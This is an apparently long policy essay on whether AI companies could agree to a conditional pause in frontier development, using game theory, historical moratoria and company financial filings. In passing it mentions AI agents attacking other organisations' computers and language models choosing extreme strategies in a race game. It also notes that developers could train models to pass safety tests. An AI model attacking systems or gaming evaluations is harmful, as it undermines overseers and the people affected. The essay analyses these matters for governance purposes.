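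In this model, a firm compares the percentage by which another month of work would raise its profits with the chance that the work would cause a disaster. If profits would rise by 5 percent and the chance of disaster is 2 percent, the firm continues regardless of what its rival does. If the chance of disaster is 8 percent, it would rather stop, but only if its rival stops too, because stopping alone would give up profits without removing the danger. The same two companies could therefore move from something like a prisoner's dilemma to something like an assurance game as AI became more dangerous, provided that both recognised the danger.

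### Repeating the game

Companies don't choose just once. Suppose they play the prisoner's dilemma every month, and each values next month's payoff at a fraction d of this month's. The fraction is low if a company is impatient or thinks that somebody may soon win the race for good. Suppose also that nobody notices cheating for k months, after which both companies race forever. A cheat earns 4 instead of 3 while nobody notices, and then 1 instead of 3. The pause holds if

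3 ≥ 4(1 − d^k) + d^k, or d^k ≥ 1/3.

d must be at least 0.33 if rivals notice after one month, and at least about 0.76 if they take four months. A company that sees a one-in-five chance each month of the race ending for good has a d of at most 0.8, so the pause could survive a four-month delay in detection but not a five-month one. A pause is therefore harder to sustain when AI seems close to automating its own development, which is when many advocates would most want one.

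The time available to respond can also shrink during a pause. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country and a follower six months behind. The follower learns a lot from the leader, so it would at first need 12 months to catch up if the leader stopped. But computing power doubles every six months even while both countries pause. After two years, a follower that broke the agreement would need only 5.74 months to catch up.

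In Gan's example, the agreement holds only while the leader's rival would need at least 6.89 months to catch up, so it fails after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring would make the agreement last 31.8 months, and doubling it would stop the agreement from holding at all. The figures depend on assumed values, but the pattern is a problem for a freeze that keeps existing AI in use, because companies would keep buying chips to serve their customers.

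More participants make a pause harder to start. If five rivals each pause with probability 0.9, and their decisions are independent, the probability that all five pause is 0.9^5, or about 59 percent. In practice the decisions would not be independent, because a company would be under more pressure to pause once four others had stopped, and a conditional promise by design makes each decision depend on the others.

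Such a promise helps most in the assurance game. If each company believes the other will stop when it does, p rises above one half and neither wants to race. But two conditional promises do not start a pause by themselves, because both companies can keep their word while continuing to race. The companies also need a common date, or someone to tell them when to stop.

In a single round of the dilemma, believing a rival's promise to pause makes cheating more attractive, because a company that races while its rival pauses gets 4, which is 1 more than if both pause. A penalty could deter cheating, but if inspectors catch half of all cheats, it must be more than 2 to outweigh that gain.

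### Models of AI races

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built the best-known early model of an AI race in a 2016 paper, *Racing to the Precipice*. In the model, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes it, several teams each choose a level of safety between 0 and 1. More safety slows a team down but makes disaster less likely if that team wins. Teams can also feel enmity, meaning they mind a rival winning. Each team has a reason to cut safety in order to win, which gives the others a reason to do the same.

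Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that extra teams and greater enmity can increase the danger. Surprisingly, knowing more about rivals' capabilities can too, since a team that knows a competitor is close may cut more corners on safety. In their model, each team chooses only once, so none can stop in response to another's decision. The model therefore helps explain why companies might fear one another, but it offers little evidence about whether a conditional promise would help.

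Later researchers let developers react to one another. In *To regulate or not* (2019), developers who ignore safety procedures move faster and save money, but risk a setback of their own. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), Fernández Domingos and Han tested a similar race on 338 people. Participants raced in pairs, each repeatedly choosing between safe development, which advanced them one step, and unsafe development, which advanced them 1.5. Each race lasted at least five rounds, then had a one-in-five chance of ending each round. Unsafe choices also raised the chance that a winner would suffer a setback, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent.

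Participants' choices did not differ significantly between maximum risks of 60 and 90 percent, although the researchers had expected people to play more safely at the higher risk. Participants' general willingness to take risks did not predict their choices either. The other player mattered more. People were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so, and falling behind also tended to push them towards it.

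This gives some support to conditional promises, because people tended to match each other's restraint as well as recklessness. It also suggests that the company in last place may be the first to break a pause. The evidence is limited because Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, and their participants were not running AI companies. In the game, a setback also hurt only the winner, whereas an AI catastrophe could hurt everyone. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) extends the same game to language models and to more than two companies, and reports that the models' strategies were more extreme than people's.

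Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, let firms slow down, stop and start again at any time. Safety research advances steadily, and disaster is possible only while the most capable model is ahead of it. Let g be the speed of safety progress as a share of the fastest possible AI progress. Let α be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them, and λ the risk of disaster per unit of time once AI is ahead of safety. If λ is constant, then

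a joint slowdown can last when λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β), and

a race can last when λ ≤ (1 − g)α.

With g = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 1, these limits are 0.5 and 1. The firms race below 0.5, and endless racing is no longer stable above 1. Between the limits, they could settle into either racing or a joint slowdown, much as in the assurance game. If safety progress speeds up to g = 0.8, the limits fall to 0.2 and 0.4, so a joint slowdown becomes possible at lower levels of danger.

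Secrecy does the most harm in the middle range. A firm that worked at full speed and hid its new models for six months would gain a lead of three months of full-speed progress over a rival keeping to the safe pace of g = 0.5. It would keep that lead even after the rival noticed and began to race. Fudenberg and Koh therefore see a use for outside evaluators who can report on unreleased models.

Fudenberg and Koh point out in *Racing to Ruin* that better monitoring has a drawback, because a firm that can quickly see whether its rival has stopped may wait and stop second. They also consider firms that suspect their rival will never stop. If trust is low, both race until disaster, and if it is high, two sensible firms almost certainly stop. With moderate trust, either outcome is possible, and somewhat faster detection can at first make an early stop less likely by reducing the risk of waiting.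 A rule that everyone stops on the same day would reduce the temptation to wait.

### What a usable pledge has to settle

In June, Anthropic left open four questions that a usable pledge has to settle: what would start a pause, what would end it, who would decide and which rivals would have to join.

A pledge's condition is easier to meet if it names fewer companies. If each rival independently had a 90 percent chance of pausing, the chance that all of them would pause would be 73 percent with three rivals and 35 percent with ten. The condition could also allow one holdout. With five rivals, requiring only four to pause would raise the chance of meeting the condition from 59 to 92 percent. But the holdout might be the most reckless company, or the one closest to a dangerous model. It would be safer to name the companies that must pause and allow exceptions only for those well behind the frontier.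 The list would need regular revision, since a company that is behind can catch up.

The signatories must also pause the same kinds of work. OpenAI and Anthropic paused different kinds in 2026, and each could truthfully have told the other that it had paused. A pledge might cover all training above a certain amount of computing power, as well as the use of AI to develop stronger AI. The signatories should define just as clearly what may continue, or customers could lose products that nobody meant to withdraw.

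A known end date can also undermine a pause. If everyone knows which round of the dilemma is the last, nobody can punish cheating in that round, so everyone has a reason to cheat. Because they expect cheating in the last round whatever they do in the round before, they have a reason to cheat in that earlier round too, and so on back to the first. Penalties that outlast the pause could prevent this, as could tying the end of the pause to progress in safety instead of a date.

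The response to a violation should allow for mistakes. If inspectors had a 2 percent chance of a false alarm each month, and any alarm ended the pause for good, the pause would have a 78 percent chance of lasting a year. A milder punishment can be enough to deter cheating in the repeated game. With d at 0.9 and a four-month delay in detection, a cheat would lose slightly more from three months of joint racing than it had gained. In reality, a company might keep the lead it had built by cheating, so the pledge might also have to require it to delete the model.

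### Coordinated pausing

*Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes that developers test their models for dangerous abilities and pause when a model fails. The model's developer stops work on it and on similar models, and the other developers are told and do the same. The developer then studies the problem and adds safeguards, and work resumes only when the models meet a safety threshold. Because a test result triggers the pause, no company has to wait for another to stop first.

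The four versions of the scheme differ mainly in who has power over the developers.

| Version | What binds developers | Who checks that they pause | Who decides when they resume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Public pressure | Nobody officially, though staff may blow the whistle | Each developer |
| Pausing agreement | A contract with penalties | The other developers | The developers together |
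| Mutual auditor | Contracts with a shared auditor | The auditor | The auditor |
| Required pausing | Law | A regulator | The regulator, on the auditor's advice |

Voluntary pausing would be the quickest to arrange. Developers would publish their test results, and outsiders would press them to stop if the results looked bad. Alaga and Schuett like this version least, because a company could design tests that its models would pass, and it might care more about money or prestige than about criticism. Events in the summer of 2026 came closest to this version, but no rival is known to have stopped work on similar models after OpenAI announced its findings about Astra.

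A contract would turn the promise into a legal duty. Alaga and Schuett suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, which OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind set up in July 2023, could make pausing a condition of membership. But courts often cannot force a company to keep such a promise, so it might pay the penalty and continue development. Alaga and Schuett propose a large penalty tied to revenue, but they doubt that developers would sign such a contract.

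Alaga and Schuett find a shared auditor particularly promising. The auditor would run the same tests on every developer's models and tell the other developers when a model failed. This might also reduce the antitrust risk of rivals planning together. In 2023, they thought only ARC Evals, since renamed METR, could do the job. METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so part of this arrangement exists. But neither company has agreed to pause if METR finds a problem at the other, which a joint pause would require.

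Alaga and Schuett think the law should eventually require pausing, since a regulator could impose fines and would answer to the public. But legislation takes time, and companies may lobby to weaken it. Alaga and Schuett prefer an auditor in the meantime, which seems right. An auditor could detect a breach and name a common stopping date, and companies could hire one without waiting for a legislature.

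Any version gives companies reasons to manipulate the trigger for a pause. A leading company might falsely report a danger to hold back its competitors, and a trailing company might do so to catch up. Alaga and Schuett propose transparent tests and protection for whistleblowers to guard against this. They also suggest keeping some test questions secret, because a company could train its models to pass the tests.

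Alaga and Schuett's scheme would not fully protect AI already in use, because they want developers to restrict access to released models that resemble one that failed a test. A bank could lose an assistant that had worked safely for months because another company's unreleased model failed. To keep existing AI in use, developers would have to drop that rule or apply it only when tests found the same danger in the released model.

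### A pledge by researchers

Employees could also make a conditional promise without their companies. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a proposal posted online for discussion, suggests that each signatory promise to stop working on more capable AI for at least K months if at least N employees of each frontier laboratory sign. Signatories could take leave, walk out or work only on safety. The provisional list of laboratories is OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta AI, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek.

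Organisers would first survey researchers to find values of N and K that enough of them would accept. They would then verify each signatory's employer but keep the names secret until every laboratory had reached N. A public website would show how many people had signed at each laboratory, without naming the laboratories. Signatories could withdraw, and would have to if they left their jobs.

This design addresses the fear of stopping alone, because nobody has to act or be named until enough others have signed. Its weakness is that every laboratory must reach N signatures. In the proposal's example, three laboratories have 27, 98 and 125 signatures. If N were 50, the laboratory with 27 would block the whole pledge, however many people signed at the other two. Dropping that laboratory from the list would remove the block but leave the company free to continue frontier development.

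The personal risks are also much greater than those of signing an open letter. Signatories could lose their jobs, and those on US H-1B visas would then have 60 days to find a new sponsor. Researchers in China might face worse. The proposal offers no completely safe way to check where someone works without alerting the employer.

Nothing would force researchers to walk out once the condition was met, although publishing their names would put pressure on them. One commenter suggested that researchers may also be losing their power to slow development, and the proposal's author partly agreed. AI already writes most of Anthropic's new code, and a company that could replace its researchers with AI would lose less from a walkout. But even if the pledge were never triggered, it would show how many researchers were willing to make a personal sacrifice, which signing the employees' *Pacing the Frontier*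 statement did not require.

### Would one company's pause spread?

Some advocates want a leading company to stop first. They argue that a three-month pause by Anthropic would put great pressure on OpenAI and Google DeepMind to follow and would convince politicians that the danger was real. Anthropic thinks a unilateral pause would mainly change who leads.

The companies' public statements favour Anthropic's prediction. Suppose five companies would each stop once a certain number of others had stopped. If those numbers are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, the first pause brings in a second company, then a third, until all five have stopped. If they are 0, 4, 4, 4 and 4, the first company pauses alone. Hassabis was asked about a pause that all the other big companies joined, and Anthropic's June condition covers the other developers at or near the frontier. On those terms, one company's pause would not bring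 in either Google DeepMind or Anthropic. It would spread only if some companies were willing to pause with fewer others than their statements describe.

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) calculates how rivals might respond to a pause for purely commercial reasons. In the starting case, three laboratories each put half their computing power into making AI more capable, and the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent. If one of them almost stops, the other two cut their share only from 50 to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57 percent. If all three almost stop, it falls to 6 percent. The lone pause achieves about 27 percent of the benefit of a joint one.

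A small slowdown might make rivals speed up. In Gan's model, their response depends on how much a company would gain by winning the race, relative to its value without winning. With three companies, rivals slow down in response only if the gain is more than three times that value. With five, the gain must be more than fifteen times that value.

Gan also finds that a voluntary pledge by all three would break down. At the slow pace that is best for them as a group, another month of delay reduces the total hazard by only 0.25 percentage points, but a competing laboratory would need a reduction of 8.3 points to accept the delay. The gap is much smaller, though still present, if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75. These figures are illustrative and are not measurements of real companies. Gan also leaves out how a lone pause might change what rivals, employees and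 governments believe, which is the effect its advocates are counting on.

There is some evidence for that effect. Axios reports that Anthropic's disclosure of Mythos's hacking abilities in April 2026 prompted the Trump administration to act as a gatekeeper for new models. But a government can restrict releases without deciding to stop training. Many employees are worried too, but Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that the signatories of the July statement he had spoken to "don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

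The repeated game gives a rough estimate of how likely the others must be to join for a company to benefit from pausing first. Suppose d is 0.9 and the company pauses alone for one month, which lowers its payoff by 1. If the others then join for good, it gains 2 in every later month, worth 2 × 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 18 today. Pausing first is then worthwhile if the chance that the others join is at least 6 percent. But if the company would lose its lead when they don't join, reducing its payoff from 1 to 0.5 in every later month, the chance must be at least 24 percent. Anthropic would therefore have a much stronger case against going first if it could not recover its lead afterwards.

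A pause could also spread to other developers even if it changes who leads. In a successful slowdown in Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the leader holds back while the follower races to catch up, and both keep to a safe pace only after that. If the follower never slows down, the leader has given up its advantage for a brief period of safety. In one of their examples, this leaves the leader slightly worse off than if it had raced throughout, with a value of 0.3396 instead of 0.3448. For the first few months, the leader might be unable to tell whether the follower will eventually slow down.

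OpenAI's pauses in 2026 were a poor test of whether a pause would spread, because the company announced its two-week halt only afterwards and did not ask anyone to join. In a better test, a leading company would announce a time-limited pause in advance, and name the companies that would have to join for it to continue and an auditor who could confirm that they had joined.

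## How have earlier voluntary pauses in research and weapons testing fared?

Biologists voluntarily paused some genetic engineering in 1974 and some bird flu research in 2012. As far as anyone knows, they kept to both pauses until they agreed to resume. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1958, each on the understanding that the others would stop too. That pause lasted until the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961. The nuclear pause is the closest precedent for a conditional pause in AI, because the participants were rivals and each feared what another could gain by cheating.

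| | Recombinant DNA | Nuclear tests | H5N1 bird flu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who paused | Molecular biologists, at the request of 11 colleagues | The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain | 39 influenza researchers |
| What stopped | Two kinds of gene-splicing experiment | Nuclear test explosions | Work to make the virus spread more easily among mammals |
| What continued | Other DNA research | Building, deploying and designing weapons | Other flu research, and publication of the disputed results |
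| Was it conditional? | No | Yes, on the other side stopping | No |
| How anyone checked | No inspections | Seismographs and intelligence agencies | No joint inspections |
| How long it lasted | About seven months | Nearly three years | A year, instead of the planned 60 days |
| What ended it | Safety guidelines | Soviet tests, after treaty talks had stalled | A declaration by the researchers |

### The recombinant DNA moratorium

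In 1972, Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford joined DNA from a virus that causes cancer in animals to DNA from *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The laboratory next planned to put this combined, or recombinant, DNA into living bacteria, but Berg dropped the experiment after another scientist, Robert Pollack, warned him of the danger. Grace (2015), in *The Asilomar Conference*, a study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, recounts that within about a year biologists found a much easier method, which required no special skills and used only materials they could buy.

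In July 1974, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues asked scientists throughout the world to join them in deferring two kinds of experiment (*Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*). One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would attach DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself inside bacteria. For experiments joining ordinary animal DNA to bacterial DNA, they asked only that scientists weigh their plans carefully. They admitted that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk". They also asked for an international conference early the next year, which gave the pause a purpose and an approximate end.

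Many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* states that the moratorium was "universally observed". Grace agrees, but relies largely on Berg's own recollection, and nobody inspected laboratories. The Soviet scientists who attended the conference were the most likely to have had something to hide, because they were involved in a secret biological weapons programme, according to Cobb (2025) in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* adds that the Soviet Union was greatly expanding this programme in 1972, just as it signed a treaty against such weapons. This does not show that Soviet biologists broke the moratorium, but outsiders would have struggled to find out if they had.

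About 150 people met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 and replaced the pause with graded safety rules. The rules required stronger containment for riskier experiments and still ruled out the most dangerous ones. Lawyers at the meeting helped bring this about. One described what might happen to scientists whose work harmed somebody, and the participants agreed on the rules the next day. Alexander Capron, in a radio report from Michigan Public (2025), recalls the lawyers' warning that if scientists did not take the lead, "there would be others who would step in". The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which provided most of the field's American funding, then made the rules a condition of its grants. Grady (2012), in *Scientists to Pause Research on Deadly Strain of Bird Flu*, dates the end of the moratorium to 1976, the year the NIH issued its guidelines.

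The agreement was less harmonious than its reputation suggests. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, soon turned against restrictions. Stanley Cohen, another signatory, complained that people at Asilomar with contrary views were afraid to voice them. Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco, had secretly applied for a patent on a key technique. The South Seattle Emerald's *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar* (2025) reports that Berg found out a few weeks before the conference and kept quiet. Cobb thinks that if the application had become public, the scientists' attempt at self-regulation would have looked like a way to get rich quick.

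The feared dangers turned out to be very small, and officials relaxed the rules as evidence accumulated. *Scientific slop*, a critique of AI's effects on genetics research, instead says that competitive pressure led scientists to abandon most of the restrictions within a decade. It concludes that Asilomar failed in substance and that voluntary AI rules are repeating its mistakes. Competition may well have sped up the relaxation, but the rules had lost most of their purpose by then. Asilomar therefore offers little evidence about whether scientists would have kept to a long pause if the danger had been real.

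### The nuclear test moratorium

On 31 March 1958, the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing nuclear weapons, but said it might start again if the United States and Britain continued. It had just finished a series of tests, and the Americans were about to begin one. The timing angered President Eisenhower, according to *Working with the Adversary* (McDonnell, 2023), a history for the research organisation CNA. Eisenhower went ahead with the American series and enlarged it, in case he decided to announce a halt afterwards. In August he agreed to stop testing at the end of October. The Soviet Union carried out 17 tests in September and October and two more in early November, which Eisenhower overlooked.

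The conditional offer therefore took seven months to become a pause, and both sides used the time to test as much as they could. AI companies that knew the starting date of a freeze would have the same reason to rush their largest training runs.

McDonnell finds it puzzling that the Soviet Union proposed a halt to testing, because the United States had better weapons and a halt would have preserved its lead. Eisenhower's science adviser thought a halt would favour the United States, but the Pentagon thought it would be a military disadvantage. This uncertainty about who would benefit may have made the offer easier to accept.

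Both governments hoped to turn the pause into a permanent treaty, but they could not agree on how to verify it. In 1958, experts thought a network of seismographs could detect underground explosions as small as 5 kilotons (5,000 tons of TNT). Data from the last American tests before the pause raised that figure to about 20 kilotons, more than the bomb dropped on Hiroshima. To catch smaller tests, the United States wanted many inspections on Soviet soil. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would accept no more than three a year. The JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains that Soviet leaders feared inspectors would spy and might discover that they had vastly exaggerated how many nuclear weapons they could deliver.

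In April 1961, American intelligence agencies judged that the Soviet Union had probably not tested in secret, because exposure would have been too embarrassing. The possibility that it had still weakened support for the pause. Robert Komer, a White House official, wrote that the military case for testing rested less on what the United States would gain than on the growing risk of hidden Soviet tests. The Americans had also exploited a loophole when Eisenhower approved nuclear experiments that each released less energy than a pound of TNT. McDonnell says these experiments at least violated the spirit of the moratorium.

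In June 1961, Khrushchev met Kennedy in Vienna and renewed a threat to cut off Western access to Berlin. Kennedy then looked for a way to end the test-ban talks so that the Soviet Union would get the blame. On 30 August, the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing, and it held its first test two days later, so it must have prepared during the pause. The United States resumed testing on 15 September, but its scientists had prepared so hurriedly that they learned little. An AI company could gain a similar advantage by preparing data and software for a training run before it withdrew from a pause.

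France had not joined the moratorium and exploded its first nuclear bomb in February 1960. The pause continued for another 18 months, which suggests that leading rivals may tolerate a holdout that is well behind them.

The talks eventually led to a narrower agreement, the 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty. It allowed underground tests but banned tests in the atmosphere, underwater and in space, which are easier to detect. Burr and Montford (2003) write in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* that pressure on both sides to test ended the moratorium and shaped the treaty. Eisenhower had offered to ban only atmospheric tests in 1959, but Khrushchev had called the offer deceptive.

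### The bird flu pause

By late 2011, two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread among ferrets, which researchers often use to study human flu. In December, the US government asked *Nature* and *Science* to withhold details that could help others copy the work, according to Scientific American's *Scientists Call for 60-Day Suspension of Mutant Flu Research* (2012). A month later, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues announced a 60-day pause. Under the terms quoted in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, they would not make H5N1 viruses that spread more easily among mammals, or experiment with live viruses already shown to spread among ferrets.

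Michael Osterholm, a member of the government's biosecurity advisory board, welcomed the pause but told CIDRAP that 60 days was too short to agree on an international plan (*Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies*). The researchers extended the pause, and while it was in force both journals published the disputed papers. Fouchier's, which appeared in June 2012, showed that as few as five mutations could be enough (Butler, 2012, *Freeze on mutant-flu research set to thaw*). The pause stopped the experiments, but knowledge of how to do them still spread. A freeze on AI training would have the same gap if developers could still publish better algorithms.

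In October 2012, Fouchier, García-Sastre and Kawaoka argued in *The pause on avian H5N1 influenza virus transmission research should be ended* that governments had reviewed the safety conditions. The reviews had not produced a common standard. Dutch advisers accepted an enhanced version of the second-highest level of laboratory containment, while Canada required the highest. In January 2013, the original 39 researchers and one more declared the pause over in *Transmission Studies Resume for Avian Flu*, writing that the pause's aims "have been met in some countries and are close to being met in others".

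### How frontier AI compares

Frontier AI has only a few leading developers, which should make a pause easier to arrange, but the number of participants probably matters less than what each could gain by breaking the pause. The astronomer Martin Rees, whom Grace cites, thinks the small size of the field helped the biologists in 1974. But the pause in nuclear testing had even fewer participants and still collapsed.

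Commercial stakes are far higher in AI. The DNA patent earned about $255 million over its lifetime. Anthropic now spends that much on computing power in less than three days, before adjusting for inflation. The South Seattle Emerald doubts that anyone could repeat Asilomar today with so much money at stake. Cobb argues that once large financial interests are involved, it is too late to do much to restrict a technology, and names AI as an example.

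There is some evidence against this pessimism. Grace found that companies followed the DNA guidelines more carefully than most universities did, although nobody required them to. Scheffler (2025) argues in *Asilomar Goes Underground* that local rules in the Boston area helped the biotechnology industry grow there. The Harvard International Review's *The Asilomar Conference and Contemporary AI Controversies* concludes from Asilomar that oversight of AI need not prevent innovation. This evidence supports safety rules more than a freeze, because companies could keep developing products under the DNA guidelines. OpenAI's and Anthropic's pauses in 2026 are more direct evidence against Cobb, though they lasted only weeks.

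An AI company could also gain more from cheating in secret than a biologist could. Academic biologists build their careers on published results, and a paper describing a forbidden experiment would have exposed its author. An AI company could secretly use a forbidden model for research. AI is closer to nuclear testing in this respect, and in both fields large violations are easy to spot but small ones are not. Dangerous AI training gets harder to detect every year as algorithms improve, whereas new data worsened the outlook for detecting nuclear tests once, in 1959.

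The biologists also paused for more manageable goals. They needed to hold a conference or review laboratory safety, and could do so within about a year. There is no sign that having a known end date encouraged cheating in either case, though in theory it does. The nuclear powers were waiting for a treaty that needed their adversary's consent. A freeze that lasted until developers knew how to build superintelligence safely would be more like the nuclear case, and could last much longer.

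In both biological cases, scientists who wanted to continue the research helped decide when it was safe to resume. Grace reports that Berg, Watson and the Asilomar organiser Maxine Singer all noticed colleagues who considered their own experiments safe and other people's risky. AI companies could easily make the same mistake if they judged for themselves whether they were ready to resume.

Governments had more influence over the biologists than they now have over AI companies. The NIH could withhold grants, and fear of legislation encouraged scientists to regulate themselves. Investors and customers fund frontier AI companies, and senior US officials have publicly rejected a pause. Legislation could give the government much more power over these companies, but a pause required by law would not be voluntary.

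In 2015, Grace compared Asilomar with AI safety and found two main differences. Leading biologists had organised the response to their own field's risks, while AI researchers rarely did so. The biologists were also dealing with immediate dangers, while people worried about AI were preparing for events at least 15 years away. Since then, the heads of AI companies have called for a slower pace and AI agents have attacked other organisations' computers, so both differences have narrowed.

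A freeze could also look unfair to countries that are behind. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews work on the Baruch Plan, a failed American proposal of 1946 for international control of nuclear technology. Researchers draw the lesson that rivals will not see a plan as fair if it locks in one country's lead. The test moratorium is a partial counterexample, since the Soviet Union proposed it while behind, though it was also the first to resume testing.

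Both sides kept their existing nuclear weapons in service throughout the moratorium, which probably made the pause easier to accept. Companies would likewise keep existing AI in use during a freeze, but people can use that AI to develop its successor, which they could not do with a stored warhead. AI developers can also try out many new methods without large training runs, while weapons designers needed test explosions to be confident that a new design worked.

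## What would a freeze cost a company, and could outsiders take its place?

Anthropic could probably afford a freeze of a year or two, because its customers pay far more than it costs to serve them. A much longer freeze would be harder to afford, because the company has promised to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on computing in the expectation that sales will keep growing. Google could afford a freeze much more easily than Anthropic, and OpenAI less easily. Developers outside the agreement might also catch up with all three companies within six to twelve months.

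### Living on existing models

Anthropic published detailed accounts in October and November 2026, before it sold shares to the public. In the first half of the year it took in $16.3 billion. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that it spent $2.4 billion answering customers' requests and $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research. The research figure probably includes other costs, because totals reported by the Chinese financial news outlet Yicai imply that all of Anthropic's computing cost about $8.9 billion in those six months. If that total is right, roughly $6.5 billion of it went on training, experiments and the company's own use of its models.

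If a freeze had ended all of that spending and no customer had left, Anthropic's operating loss of $0.7 billion would have become a profit of about $5.8 billion. Even if the freeze had also cost it nearly half its revenue, its operating loss would have been no larger than it was.

In practice, the company could not save that much. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, counted $630 billion of computing contracts in the October filing and found that Anthropic must pay for 70 percent of them even if it doesn't use the capacity. If it had still had to pay 70 percent of its computing bill in the first half of the year, the savings would have offset a loss of only about a sixth of its revenue.

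Anthropic's bills also grow. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that a week later the company raised its total commitments to $895.4 billion. Yicai reports that $69.8 billion of this falls due by the end of September 2027, and $447.5 billion by the end of 2030. Third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, or about $68 billion a year. The table shows what would happen if sales stayed at that rate and Anthropic bought no computing beyond its commitments.

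| Billions of dollars | First year | Each later year to the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 68 | 68 |
| Committed computing and infrastructure | 70 | 116 |
| Other costs, without charitable donations | 23 | 23 |
| Shortfall | 25 | 71 |

Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September (Nolan, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, 2026). It then raised $81.3 billion from its share sale (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). At these rates the money would run out some time in 2030. This rough projection is pessimistic in one respect, because about $214 billion of the commitments come with termination rights or depend on conditions such as a partner finding finance. A freeze might frighten lenders enough that some of these commitments would be cancelled.

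Anthropic could also rent out the chips it no longer needed for training. If it paused alone, it would find eager customers, but they would be its rivals. In a joint pause, every company would be trying to rent out its spare chips at once, and rental prices would fall.

Sales might well keep growing during a freeze, but about 80 percent of first-half revenue came from businesses that pay according to use, and many of them can cut back or quit with little or no notice. In a joint freeze, no member could attract customers with a better model, so members would compete on price instead. Nolan reports that price cuts and discounts already took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters.

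Shareholders would probably lose more than the company's accounts suggest. Anthropic's first trade put its value at more than $2 trillion (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). That is about 30 times its annualized third-quarter revenue, a price that makes sense only if investors expect a lot of growth. If a freeze led them to value Anthropic at ten times revenue, its market value would fall by two-thirds.

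Outside shareholders could not easily force Anthropic to end a pause. Under the structure set out in its *Form S-1* (2026), the founders' holding company has 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance profit against its stated public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. This duty would give the directors some legal protection if they chose a costly pause.

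Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as a plan to have AI improve AI and a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails. He also concludes that the company will admit outside evaluators but will not otherwise limit the pace of frontier development on its own. That was slightly too strong, because a month later Anthropic adopted a short waiting period on its own. The risk of losing to rivals is a reason to refuse a unilateral pause, but a much weaker reason to refuse a joint one, in which rivals would give up the same thing.

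### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI started from a weaker financial position. It took in $13.07 billion in 2025 and spent $34 billion, according to accounts that reached the press and are summarised in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Close to half of that spending went to Microsoft, its largest supplier of computing power. To break even, OpenAI would have had to cut its costs by more than 60 percent without losing any customers. The summary does not separate the cost of training from the cost of serving customers, so it can't be used to repeat the Anthropic calculation for OpenAI.

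These figures are a year old, and OpenAI has grown since. But a company that spends more than it earns depends on new investment, and a freeze would remove much of what investors are paying for. Investors had become more cautious even without a freeze. Yicai reported in November that OpenAI had lowered the target for its latest funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion.

Google is in a different position because AI models are a small part of what it sells. Its parent company, Alphabet, took in more than $400 billion in 2025, mostly from advertising, and made a profit of about $130 billion. It could pay for Google DeepMind's staff and data centres through a freeze of many years without outside funding. It could also afford to sell frozen models cheaply for longer than its rivals.

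However, a freeze could cost Google revenue from Anthropic, which has committed about $121 billion to Google's cloud business. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Anthropic's S-1*, adds about $161 billion in leases for systems built on Google's own chips, which Anthropic arranged through the chipmaker Broadcom. Google would not receive all of that second sum. If a freeze forced Anthropic to renegotiate, Google would be one of the largest losers, even though it had agreed to the same freeze.

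These differences affect how credible each promise to pause is. Hassabis can offer to stop with little risk to his employer's survival, but Altman could do the same only if his investors were patient or the pause were short.

### What existing AI could still deliver

Businesses were still finding uses for existing models when these accounts appeared. The number of customers paying Anthropic more than $100,000 a year rose from 950 to 11,900 in the twelve months to September 2026. Rijo reports that the company's net revenue retention was about 900 percent, which means customers who were already paying a year earlier were spending about nine times as much. Some of this growth came from better models, which a freeze would prevent, so nobody can say how much of the growth would have continued without them.

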